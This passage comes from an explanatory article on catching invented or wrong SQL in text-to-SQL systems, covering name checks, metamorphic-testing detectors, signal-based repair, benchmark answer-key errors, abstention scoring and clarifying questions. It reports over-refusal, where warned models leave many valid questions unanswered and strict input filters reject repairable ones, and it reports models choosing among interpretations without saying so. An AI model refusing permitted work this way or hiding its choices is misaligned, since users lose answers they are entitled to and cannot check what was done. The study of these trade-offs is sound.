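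Some semantic layers also enforce their definitions with software, which returns an error if a query asks for an undefined measure. Business terms such as "return rate" can then be checked as reliably as column names, although someone has to define each term first. The benchmark tested only the written document, so it doesn't show how much enforcement would add.

### Errors that return later in a conversation

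A wrong query that passes the check can also affect later ones, because chat systems often keep earlier questions and queries in the prompt. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, studied how errors develop over a series of related questions. They took the 500 questions in BIRD-mini, a small version of BIRD, and broke each reference query into simpler queries that build up to the full one. This produced 1,384 steps, each with its own question. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, answered these questions both with and without the earlier steps in the prompt.

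A program then labelled each query using fixed rules based on the taxonomy of Qu and colleagues. For each type of error, the researchers calculated two probabilities:

- recurrence = Pr(error type in the final query | same type in an earlier step)
- emergence = Pr(error type in the final query | not in any earlier step)

When the models could see the conversation history, recurrence was higher for most combinations of model and error type, and emergence was lower. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3% without the history and 37.6% with it.

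Moore and colleagues do not claim that earlier errors cause later ones. A model might copy its own mistakes, but it would also fit the results, and be simpler, if the history made successive queries more alike, so that both errors and their absence tend to persist. The researchers suggest testing whether early schema checks would reduce later errors. A schema check would miss the made-up department in output B, which would remain in the prompt, though removing invalid queries from the history still seems sensible.

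The labels are approximate. Nobody compared them systematically with human judgments, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions for the individual steps. The rule for schema contradictions also flags some patterns that don't involve invented names, such as `table.*`, a common way to select all of a table's columns.

Four of the six rules need the reference query because they flag columns, values, joins or clauses that differ from it or that it doesn't contain. A live system has no reference query, since its task is to write one, so these rules can only run on a benchmark. The rule for schema contradictions needs only the generated query and the schema, and most of the rule for faulty arithmetic needs only the generated query.

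### What the schema cannot reveal

Name checks miss three kinds of fault in particular, and each can occur in the `employees` table:

| Request | Part of the generated query | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "List employees from highest to lowest paid" | `ORDER BY id DESC` | a real but wrong column |
| "Show salaries for my department" | `WHERE dept_id = 3` | an invented value |
| "Show all employees" | `WHERE salary > 0` | an unrequested filter |

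The third query leaves out anyone whose salary is missing from the table, though it looks harmless. All three queries would run, and they would pass a name check because every column they use is in the schema.

Further lookups help only a little. A program could check whether department 3 exists, but it probably does, and the user's department might be 7. A query that names a nonexistent department may still be faithful to the request, as it was when the user asked about department 40. Each of these conditions would be correct for some other request, so no rule based on the schema alone could forbid it.

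## The view that the meaning of a query has to be tested too

A name check doesn't catch the invented `dept_id = 3`, so some researchers think name checks cover only the easy cases. They argue that the most dangerous inventions are valid SQL that answers a different question, so a detector has to compare the query with what the user meant, without a reference query.

*Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with an analysis of 3,968 wrong queries that GPT-4o-mini and a small DeepSeek coding model wrote for questions from Spider. About 3% broke SQL's grammar, and 16% failed for other reasons, such as naming a table that doesn't exist. Almost 78% ran and gave the wrong answer.

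Lin and colleagues call this last group intent-violating hallucinations. In one example, a user asks which customers placed orders in 2024, and the model writes `order_date = '2024'`. The column holds full dates such as 2024-05-03, so nothing matches, and the user may conclude that nobody ordered anything. The category also includes omissions, such as leaving out the instruction to remove duplicates, so 78% overstates the share of hidden inventions.

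Researchers have tested three detectors for such errors on SQL, but only with well-formed questions.

### Testing without an answer key

Two of the three detectors use metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to know. Suppose a program calculates sines and returns 0.479 for sin(0.5). A tester without a table of sines can't tell whether that is right. But sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so the tester can also run the program on π − 0.5. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

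The rule connecting the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. It defines how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For the `employees` table, one such relation is that everyone listed as earning more than 60,000 must also be listed as earning more than 50,000. If the results of a model's queries for those two questions break this rule, at least one query is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing anyone's salary.

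Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a faulty program that returns zero for every input still satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x).

### Two stages of checks in SQLHD

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing*, built a detector called SQLHD with 17 relations. Eight apply to schema linking, where the model only lists the tables and columns that match the question. The other nine apply to logical synthesis, where the model receives that list along with the question and writes the query. Here are six of the relations, with examples constructed for the `employees` table:

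| Stage | Change to the question | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema linking | replace a comparison with a synonym | "more than 50,000" becomes "over 50,000" | same tables and columns |
| Schema linking | replace a comparison with its opposite | "more than 50,000" becomes "less than 50,000" | same tables and columns |
| Schema linking | replace a thing with an unrelated one | "salaries" becomes "names" | different tables or columns |
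| Logical synthesis | add an opening phrase | "Tell me" goes in front | same result |
| Logical synthesis | reverse a superlative | "highest" becomes "lowest" | different result |
| Logical synthesis | widen a comparison | "greater than" becomes "not less than" | at least as many rows |

In the first stage, a program compares the lists for the original and changed questions. For six of the eight relations, it raises a flag if the lists differ. For the other two, which swap in an unrelated thing or a different schema, it raises a flag if the lists are the same. If the first stage finds nothing, SQLHD runs both queries and compares their results in the second. A person then inspects the discrepancies to decide whether a hallucination caused them, so the published procedure isn't fully automatic.

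Yang and colleagues give an example about students who don't own a cat. When the question began with "Show me", the model wrote a query that returned 35 rows. Without those words, it used different table and column names, and the query failed or returned nothing. This difference violates the opening-phrase relation. But the query that returned rows was also wrong. Its `LEFT JOIN` keeps every student whether or not the condition about cats holds, so the result would include cat owners. A violation doesn't show which query is wrong, or whether both are.

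Some of the relations also contain mistakes that would produce false alarms even if the model's queries were perfect. One of the six requires the columns to stay the same when a condition is removed from the question, but a correct list should drop any column that only that condition used. The paper also gives replacing "greater than" with "exceeds" as an example of two different relations, one that leaves the range unchanged and one that narrows it.

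The tests used GLM-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, and also GLM-4 combined with TA-SQL, Qu and colleagues' method for reducing hallucinations. GLM-4 and ChatGPT each altered the Spider and BIRD development questions, producing four test sets. SQLHD's F1 scores ranged from 69.36% to 82.76%.

### What an F1 score means in practice

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged queries that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that the detector flags. The formula is

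F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model writes 100 queries and 20 of them are wrong. With the precision and recall behind SQLHD's lowest and highest scores, the outcome would be roughly as follows:

| | Lowest F1 (GLM-4, a BIRD set) | Highest F1 (GLM-4 with TA-SQL, a Spider set) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54.55% | 72.41% |
| Recall | 95.24% | 96.55% |
| F1 | 69.36% | 82.76% |
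| Wrong queries caught | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong queries missed | 1 | 1 |
| Correct queries flagged | 16 | 7 |

The two detectors catch the same number of wrong queries, and the difference in F1 comes almost entirely from false alarms. With the lower-scoring detector, nearly half of the warnings would be about correct queries, and users might soon start ignoring the warnings.

F1 also depends on how many queries are wrong. A detector that catches 95% of wrong queries and flags 10% of correct ones has an F1 of 67% if 10 of 100 queries are wrong, 81% if 20 are wrong and 93% if 50 are wrong. A higher score on a harder benchmark may therefore just mean that the model generating the queries made more mistakes there.

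This makes the SQLHD scores hard to interpret. If accuracy has its usual meaning in the paper, the published figures imply that only about 3% to 11% of the BIRD samples counted as hallucinations. Models of that period got far more of BIRD wrong, so Yang and colleagues must have counted something narrower than wrong queries. They don't explain how they decided which samples contained a hallucination. They also claim that SQLHD outperforms self-evaluation, where a model judges its own query, but they don't report any self-evaluation scores.

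### Rewrites aimed at known mistakes

Lin and colleagues' detector, MRSQLGen, chooses its rewrites based on the mistakes a query is likely to contain. Lin and colleagues defined ten types of intent-violating hallucination from their collection of wrong Spider queries. The most common were faulty joins, in 39% of cases, and faulty conditions, in 19%. They then wrote 26 rewriting rules aimed at the ten types.

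For a new question, the system looks up the ten most similar past cases and picks rules for the types of mistake that occurred in them. A rule might change the intent slightly (from "above 100" to "below 100"), split the task into steps, state something implicit in the question, or add a reminder to check for a particular mistake. A second language model applies the rules, and the original model writes a query for each new version of the question.

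The system runs all the queries and counts how many of the expected relations fail. It flags the original query if

number of violated relations > ρ · n

where n is the number of rewrites and ρ is a threshold. Lin and colleagues call this a majority vote, but they found that 80% worked best, so the original query has to lose by a wide margin.

In the example about orders in 2024, the original query returns nothing, and the paper shows three of the rewrites:

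| Rewritten question | Customers returned | Expected relation to the original result | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | Bob, Charlie | contained in it | no |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | contains it | yes |
| Orders in 2024, with step-by-step instructions | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | identical to it | no |

The second relation holds because any list contains the empty list. Two violations out of three is 67%, which is below the threshold, so MRSQLGen would need more failed relations from other rewrites to flag this query.

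Lin and colleagues tested MRSQLGen on BIRD and on the half of Spider that they hadn't used to define the mistakes. They removed queries that failed to run, so every wrong query in the test was one that an execution check would miss. For one comparison, they used GPT-5.1, a stronger model, to judge each query against its question without running it.

| Model that wrote the SQL | MRSQLGen F1, Spider | GPT-5.1 judge F1, Spider | MRSQLGen F1, BIRD | GPT-5.1 judge F1, BIRD |
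|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.487 | 0.694 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.670 | 0.470 | 0.756 | 0.620 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.805 | 0.409 | 0.944 | 0.486 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.620 | 0.340 | 0.870 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.699 | 0.286 | 0.755 | 0.544 |

MRSQLGen scored higher in every row. On Spider, the judge flagged every wrong query from the three open models, but 74% to 83% of its flags were false alarms. The comparison on BIRD is fairer because the list of known mistakes came from Spider. Every MRSQLGen score is higher on BIRD than on Spider, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many of each model's queries were wrong, so part of that rise may reflect a higher error rate.

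Choosing rewrites by the type of mistake seems to help. With GPT-4o on BIRD, F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.568 when the system used ten general rewrites instead.

### Signals from the database and the model

*SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of error in the query instead of rewriting the question. Nine of these signs come from the database and five from a language model.

One of their examples asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The correct answer is 26, but the model's query returned 0. It searched for `jesenik` in lower case and for `'Female'` where the database stores `'F'`. It also matched client numbers with account numbers, which identify different things. If only the two search values had been corrected, the query would have returned 23, which is still wrong but looks much more believable than 0.

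Several of the database signals apply here:

- A condition matches no rows, like the search for `jesenik`.
- The whole result is empty, or contains a column of nothing but zeros or missing values.
- The query joins two columns that the schema doesn't connect.
- The query uses more tables than it needs.

Other database signals show whether a value also appears in a more suitable column, or whether another table has the same columns. The model produces its five signals in a single call: whether the query contradicts the question or the background notes, whether the model has enough information to judge the query, whether another column would fit as well, how confident the model is about each clause, and whether the query is correct overall.

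Any of these signals can be wrong. SQLens therefore treats them as votes and estimates how reliable each one is from the pattern of agreement among them:

θ\* = argmin_θ −log Σ_Y p_θ(Λ, Y)

Λ is the set of votes, Y is whether the query is right, which is unknown, and θ holds the estimated reliabilities. The sum runs over both possibilities for Y, so the method needs no reference answers. It gives each query a probability of being wrong, then uses these probabilities to train the final classifier.

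Gong and colleagues tested SQLens on BIRD and Spider with queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated, both from a plain prompt and as the model inside three existing text-to-SQL systems. The table shows the BIRD results. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Source of the queries | Share wrong before repair | SQLens F1 | F1 from flagging every query | Queries fixed | Queries broken |
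|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 52.9% | 58.1% | 66 | 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 61% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 40% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 32% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 40 | 12 |

SQLens did far better than asking Claude whether its own query was right, which gave an F1 between 14% and 57%. But in three of the four rows, flagging every query would have given a slightly higher F1 than SQLens. This is partly a weakness of F1, since flagging every query is useless, but it also shows that SQLens detects errors only moderately well. Except with DIN-SQL, it missed more than half of the wrong queries.

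The repair results are more encouraging. SQLens gives the model one problem at a time, starting with the most serious, and a final check chooses between the old and new queries. Of the queries generated with the plain prompt, it fixed 66 and broke 16. When Claude reviewed the same queries without being told what was wrong, it fixed 22 and broke 21. Accuracy rose most for DIN-SQL, which had the most errors to fix, by about 20 percentage points.

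An empty or otherwise abnormal result is the most precise of the common signals, but also the most likely to perform worse outside the benchmark. Across the three existing systems, such a result indicated a wrong query at least 98% of the time. BIRD's builders revised questions with empty answers, so an empty result there almost certainly means the query is wrong. If a real user asked about the nonexistent department 40, a correct query would return an empty result, and the signal would flag it as wrong.

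### When every rewrite produces the same guess

None of these studies tested malformed questions. A short example with the garbled request from earlier, `show salry emp from where dept top ???`, suggests what might go wrong. Output B answered it with the employees in department 3. Suppose the table contains four people:

| id | name | salary | dept_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 52,000 | 3 |
| 2 | Ben | 61,000 | 7 |
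| 3 | Cleo | 48,000 | 3 |
| 4 | Dev | 70,000 | 1 |

Output B returns Ana and Cleo. To apply the opening-phrase relation, the tester adds "Tell me" to the start of the request and has the model write another query, which should return the same result. If the new query uses department 7, it returns Ben, and the detector flags the difference. If the new query also uses department 3, it returns Ana and Cleo again, so the detector misses the invented department.

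The second outcome is quite likely if the blind-guess account is right, because "Tell me" gives the model no reason to choose another department. Agreement between the queries would then show only that the model guesses consistently.

A guess doesn't have to be completely stable to escape. Suppose a detector makes ten rewrites, each with the same independent chance of producing department 3 again, and any other department violates the relation. The chance that the detector flags output B is then:

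| Chance that a rewrite repeats the guess | Flagged if more than 80% must disagree | Flagged if more than half must disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | over 99% |
| 30% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 1% | 38% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the 80% threshold, a guess that recurs only half the time is almost certain to pass. A lower threshold would catch more guesses but raise more false alarms. When Lin and colleagues flagged a query after a single violation, recall for GPT-4o on BIRD rose from 69% to 87%, while precision fell from 70% to 49%.

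The same problem seems to occur with clean questions. Lin and colleagues also tested SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question several times and looks for differences between the answers. It caught only 6% to 42% of the wrong queries, because the models tended to write nearly the same query each time. Rewriting the question helped a great deal, but MRSQLGen still missed 44% of GPT-4o's wrong queries on Spider, compared with 3% of CodeLlama's. Some of those misses came from choosing unsuitable rules. Still, if stronger models repeat their mistakes more consistently, this kind of test will work less well on current models than on the older ones in these studies.

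Garbled wording could also affect the rewriting. MRSQLGen relies on a language model to rephrase the question, and that model might tidy the request into "Show the salaries in the top department". Every later query would then share that interpretation, so their agreement would not be evidence of what the user meant.

Relations that require the result to change might reveal some of these guesses. If "top" becomes "bottom" in the garbled request, the result should probably change. A model that ignores the word and returns department 3 both times would violate the relation. But this test works only because the user typed a word that has an opposite. Rewriting the request can't reverse the 3, because the user never typed it.

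SQLens might do better with output B, but only through its language-model signals. Department 3 exists, the result looks normal and there are no joins to check, so the database signals would not flag the query. A model asked to connect each part of the query with part of the question might flag the 3, because nothing in the question corresponds to it. On BIRD, this signal caught between 5% and 12% of the wrong queries from the three existing systems. It might catch more on garbled questions, where the missing connection is easier to see.

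Disagreement between rewrites could also help identify unclear requests. If five versions of a request produce five different departments, the request is probably unclear, and the system should ask the user what they meant instead of trying to repair the query.

### Waiting time and false alarms

All three methods take more time and computation than a name check. SQLHD makes about twelve model calls per question, and Yang and colleagues put the total at under three seconds and a few cents. Stopping early when the first few relations hold halves the number of calls and lowers F1 by less than two percent. With GPT-4o, MRSQLGen took an average of 54 seconds per Spider question and 73 seconds per BIRD question, and its extra queries also add load to the database. Gong and colleagues intend SQLens for checking queries offline, because its repeated corrections may be too slow for someone waiting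 for an answer.

A minute's wait may be acceptable for a financial report that people will rely on for months, but not for a quick search. False alarms matter less if they lead to another check than if they make the system block or rewrite the query.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The published scores also depend on the reference queries. Both Lin and colleagues and Gong and colleagues count a query as wrong if its result differs from the reference query's result, so a mistake in the reference query can make a correct query count as a hallucination.

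The January 2026 audit by Jin and Zhu found that such mistakes are common. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query, running test queries against the database to look for problems. Human experts then checked everything the agent flagged and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples checked | 498 | 121 |
| Examples with errors | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |
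| Query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong specialist knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |

One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten children. If a model correctly left them out, the benchmark could still mark its query wrong. A detector that accepted the query would then lose points for missing a hallucination.

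Spider 2.0-Snow is a newer benchmark than the Spider that the three detectors used, so only the BIRD figures bear directly on their scores.

Jin and Zhu also corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. The corrections affected 48 of the questions. On average, about 16 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

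Changes on this scale would distort any measure of a detector. Suppose 30 of 100 queries are truly wrong, but the faulty key marks 8 of them as right and 16 correct queries as wrong, so that it lists 38 queries as wrong. A perfect detector would flag the 30 truly wrong queries, but only 22 of those flags would match the key. Its measured precision would be 22/30, its recall 22/38 and its F1 about 65%.

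This probably exaggerates the effect, because some answers in the audit changed when a corrected question led the system to write a different query. The distortion would also be smaller for weak models, since most of their queries are wrong under either answer key. But it still makes small differences between detectors on BIRD hard to trust.

Lin and colleagues checked part of their labelling by examining 100 queries that were marked as right because they matched the reference result, although they were written differently. They found that 98 were correct. They report no similar check of queries marked as wrong, such as the correct query in the kindergarten example.

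## Refusing a bad question before any SQL is written

The name checks and metamorphic tests apply to a query that a model has already written. Another position is that, before writing any SQL, the system should recognise when a question is malformed, irrelevant to the database or unanswerable, and then abstain or ask the user what they meant. Given `show salry emp from where dept top ???`, such a system would ask about "top" instead of guessing a department number.

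The studies of abstention tested well-formed questions, including ambiguous and unanswerable ones, so they are indirect evidence about malformed input.

### How TrustSQL scores an abstention

In most text-to-SQL benchmarks, every question has an answer. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, built one in which half of the test questions do not. They call a question feasible if a SQL query on the given database can answer it. Their infeasible questions fall into five types, illustrated here with a database about orchestras:

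| Why no query can answer it | Example |
|---|---|
| The missing column resembles an existing one | "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" |
| The missing column would fit the database well | "Which orchestra has the most members?" |
| The missing column belongs to another subject | "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?" |
| The task is beyond SQL | "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance." |
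| The answer needs outside knowledge | "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?" |

The score depends on a penalty, c:

| | Correct query | Wrong query | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Infeasible question | impossible | −c | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, expressed as a percentage. Lee and colleagues set c to 0, to 10, or to the number of questions in the test. With the last setting, a single mistake makes the total negative. For feasible questions, the scoring works the same way as the confidence-threshold rule described earlier.

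Suppose a test has 50 feasible and 50 infeasible questions. One system always answers and gets 40 of the feasible questions right. Another always abstains. A third answers 32 of the feasible questions, 30 of them correctly, and abstains on 45 of the infeasible ones.

| System | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40 | −20 | −560 |
| Always abstains | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious | 75 | 68 | 5 |

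The system that always answers scores lower than the one that never answers, even when there is no penalty for mistakes. With a penalty of 10 points per mistake, the cautious system also scores lower than the one that never answers, because its seven mistakes subtract 70 points.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four datasets, and with a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 scores were above 50. One method scored 50.1 on Spider by writing a single correct query and abstaining from everything else. The other scored 51.4 on questions about flights, using GPT-3.5 to write the SQL and GPT-4o to check both the question and the query. It answered 9% of the feasible questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for GPT-3.5 without the checks.

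These comparisons depend heavily on the even split between feasible and infeasible questions. With c at 10, a system that always answers and gets every feasible question right beats constant abstention only if more than 11 in 12 questions are feasible. A company would have to look at its own users' questions to know whether that many are feasible.

On three of the four datasets, when GPT-3.5 wrote the SQL, having GPT-4o check the question lost far fewer correct answers than having it check the query. Judging from the published scores, the question check stopped about 89% of the infeasible questions about hospital records, while the share of feasible questions answered correctly fell only from 82.3% to 81.8%. The query check lowered that share to 16.2%. On Spider, which has many unfamiliar databases, the question check stopped about 96% of the infeasible questions but lowered the share of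 feasible ones answered correctly from 54.5% to 38.0%, while the query check lowered it only to 50.7%.

Some infeasible questions passed both checks. For the question about attendance capacity, the model averaged the `attendance` column and returned 1,326.4. The column exists and the query runs, but the result is the average number of people who came, not how many the venue could hold.

### From a confidence score to a refusal

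A system can also base its decision on how uncertain the model was. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, used the entropy of each token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible choices:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

A token's entropy, H, is zero if one choice has all the probability. The uncertainty of the whole query is the highest entropy of any token in it, because one wrong token can make the whole query wrong. For GPT-4, which did not provide all the probabilities, the measure was instead the average log-probability of the tokens it chose.

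A selective classifier uses this score to show or withhold the query. The simplest version uses a fixed cut-off. Another, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability of error and rejects queries above 50%. A third fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones, and assigns each new query to the more likely curve. All three run after the model has written the SQL, so they protect the user from a bad query but don't stop the model from writing one.

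The two-curve method gave the best balance. Averaged over five models and four test sets, it caught 80% of the errors, but 36% of the queries it rejected were correct. The fixed cut-off caught 87%, and 47% of its rejections were correct queries. Three of the test sets used databases or query structures unlike those in training, and on these the system returned only one or two correct answers for every five requests. On the hospital data, which differed less from the training data, wrongful rejections were as low as 10% for some models.

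Somov and Tutubalina also found that the classifier was more likely to catch a query written for an irrelevant question than a wrong query for a relevant one. The models were fairly confident in their wrong queries for relevant questions.

This suggests that the most badly malformed input may be the easiest to catch. A string of fragments with no recognisable meaning might behave like an irrelevant question and produce high uncertainty. A question with one misread word is closer to a relevant question with a wrong query, and the model may answer it confidently.

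Whether the guessed department number gets flagged depends on the score used. Suppose there are 12 departments. If the model assigns them equal probability, the entropy at that token is 2.48 (using natural logarithms), and the weakest-token rule would probably flag the query. If training has biased the model towards department 3, giving it 90% of the probability, the entropy drops to 0.56. Averaging across tokens hides even the equal-probability guess. In a 20-token query with 19 certain tokens and a one-in-twelve guess, the average log-probability is the same as if every token had a probability of 88%.

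*LatentRefusal* (2026) describes a small classifier that decides whether to refuse a question before the model writes anything. It uses the model's internal activity as the model processes the prompt, which avoids generating several queries and comparing them. The schema takes up most of the prompt, so the classifier has to suppress it to find the few signs that the question doesn't fit. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

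### Six kinds of bad question in SQUAB

A single refusal rate can hide large differences between types of question. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) introduces a program that generates ambiguous and unanswerable questions from any table. The paper's examples use a table of basketball players with the columns `Player`, `Team`, `FG%` and `3FG%`. The last two are shooting percentages.

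| Category | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Column ambiguity | "List the field goals percentages of each player." | two columns fit |
| Scope ambiguity | "List the player that every team supports." | one player for all teams, or one for each |
| Attachment ambiguity | "List players and teams with 3FG% above 50%" | unclear what the condition applies to |
| Missing column | "What is the number of Fouls for LeBron James?" | the table has no fouls |
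| Undefined calculation | "What is the efficiency score of LeBron James?" | SQL could calculate it, but nobody has defined it |
| Out of scope | "What will be the final score of the Chicago Bulls' upcoming game?" | standard SQL can't forecast |

For the unanswerable questions, the researchers told four models from 2024 to say when a question was not answerable. In each cell, the first percentage is for tables from a public benchmark and the second is for tables from an enterprise database.

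| Model | Missing column | Undefined calculation | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% / 41% | 43% / 45% | 91% / 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% / 28% | 29% / 24% | 90% / 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 35% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When a column was missing, the models often tried to supply it and wrote invalid queries. This is direct evidence that unanswerable questions lead to SQL containing elements that aren't in the schema, though Papicchio and colleagues don't count these elements.

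Ambiguous questions were hard in a different way, because the model had to return every valid query. On questions that asked only for certain columns of the enterprise tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score fell from 0.95 when the wording was clear to 0.06 when it was ambiguous.

### Do current models notice?

Models have improved since then, but they still rarely object to a flawed question unless prompted to. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made a flawed version of each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, usually by rewriting the question and sometimes by removing part of the schema. They gave the original and flawed versions to 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, with three prompts. The first only asked for SQL, the second added that the question might contain errors, and the third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the originals.

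| | No warning | Told there may be errors | Told there is a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions recognised | 32% | 67% | 93% |
| Original questions that received a query | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Per 1,000 questions, 50 of them flawed: flaws recognised | 16 | 34 | 47 |
| Per 1,000 questions, 50 of them flawed: good questions left without a query | 11 | 92 | 453 |

The last two rows apply the averages to a hypothetical mix of questions. If one question in 20 is flawed, the mild warning helps the average model recognise 18 more flaws but leaves 81 more good questions unanswered. Without a warning, wrongful refusals were about as rare as on solvable coding tasks. Jin and Zhu found that some BIRD questions are ambiguous, so some refusals of the original questions may have been justified.

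With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved a much better trade-off than average, recognising 71% of the flaws while still writing a query for 99.5% of the originals. Without any warning, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the most flaws, at 49%.

Models detected contradictions far more often than vagueness. With the mild warning, they detected 97% of questions that contradicted themselves and 92% of those that contradicted the schema, but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those with an unclear intent. A request that breaks off before its main condition probably counts as having an unclear intent. But the flawed questions in this benchmark read naturally, and visible damage such as `???` might be easier to detect.

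The researchers also classified 8,000 failures by what the model did. In 73% of them, it added an unsupported interpretation, value or substitute. In one example, a request for the "person with id 5" became a query about an actor, although the schema gave no reason to choose actors. These additions are off-question elements, so current models do invent things when a question is flawed. The study doesn't report how often they do so on the original questions.

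### Repairing the question instead

The main objection to strict input filters is that they reject many questions a model could have repaired, such as "Shw salry of all employes". A filter that rejected all 500 misspelled questions in the GLARE test described earlier would have prevented 102 failures but lost 398 correct answers. Under TrustSQL's scoring of feasible questions, such a filter is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 3.9 times the credit for a correct answer.

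Defenders of input checks can reply that a system could show the user its interpretation of a question and let them correct it, instead of refusing the question or silently repairing it. A line such as "Showing employees in department 3" would reveal the guess in output B to someone who can't read SQL.

Stating how a question was interpreted works only if the statement is accurate and says that the model made a choice. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested both conditions on clearly worded requests that left one calculation open. One example is "average rental price per day" for two films, one rented for two days at $6 and the other for six days at $6. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. When four recent Claude and GPT models stated which interpretation they had used,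 the statement matched the SQL in 99–100% of responses. But they mentioned that there was a choice in only 38–70% of the 204 open requests, even though the prompt asked them to state such assumptions. A stated interpretation is therefore likely to be accurate, but it may not tell the user that there was a choice, which is what the user most needs to check.

According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's assistant rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while the Databricks assistant asks a clarifying question if its developers have told it to. When these assistants do answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it.

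Xu and colleagues propose answering every interpretation of a request at once. Their system first decides whether the request is ambiguous and, if it is, writes a separate query for each interpretation. This needed 35 to 41 fewer replies from a simulated user per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question did. The approach suits a request with two or three plausible interpretations better than one so garbled that the system's interpretations may not include what the user meant.

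Clarifying questions also burden users, so a system can limit them to cases where the reply would change the result. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) ran the candidate queries first and compared their answers. In 1,920 simulated conversations about sales data, returning the result of a single query gave 580 wrong answers. Asking about every uncertainty gave no wrong answers, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. The selective methods also gave no wrong answers, and they asked about 0.8 questions per conversation instead of four. These results assume that the user's real meaning is among the candidates and that every reply is truthful.

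The garbled request could work the same way with the four employees listed earlier. If "top" means the highest-paid person, the answer is Dev. If it means the department with the highest average salary, the answer is still Dev, who is alone in department 1, so the system doesn't need to ask which of the two the user meant. But if "top" could also mean the department with the largest total salary, the answer under that reading is Ana and Cleo, and the system has to ask.

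A clarifying question can be limited to the unclear part of a request. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes an earlier method that labels each word of a request as ambiguous, unanswerable or neither. With these labels, a system could accept "salry" as "salary" and ask only about "top". Tests of clarification, however, have concentrated on other problems. BIRD-Interact, a benchmark described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), covers vague intent, unspecified SQL details and missing specialist knowledge, but has no separate category for broken wording.

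### Which mistake costs more?

When a system wrongly refuses a question, the user sees the refusal, loses some time and can rephrase, although people who meet many refusals may stop using the system. A wrong answer that nobody notices can end up in a report or a decision. Xu and colleagues mention an influential economic study, done without a language model, which found that the economies of countries with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. With corrected data and a different way of averaging, the result was growth of 2.2%.

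Let p be the chance that the query is right, R the cost of refusing a question that the system would have answered correctly, and W the cost of a silent wrong answer. Showing the reading costs the user a little effort, k, and fails when the user overlooks a wrong reading, which happens with probability m. The expected costs are then:

- answering silently: (1 − p)W
- refusing: pR
- showing the reading: k + m(1 − p)W

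With invented values of p = 0.8, R = 1, W = 10 and k = 0.1, the expected loss is 2.0 for answering silently and 0.8 for refusing. For showing the interpretation it is 0.1 + 2m, where m is the share of wrong interpretations that users overlook, so showing it is better than refusing if m is below 35%. Nobody knows whether real users are that attentive. The simulated user in the study by Xu and colleagues always recognised the interpretation it wanted, but a person in a hurry may not read the one shown above the result.

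## How far invented elements should lower trust in AI-written code

When a system writes code instead of asking what the user meant, some of that code will contain invented names. Programmers disagree about how much an invented name should lower their trust in the rest of the code.

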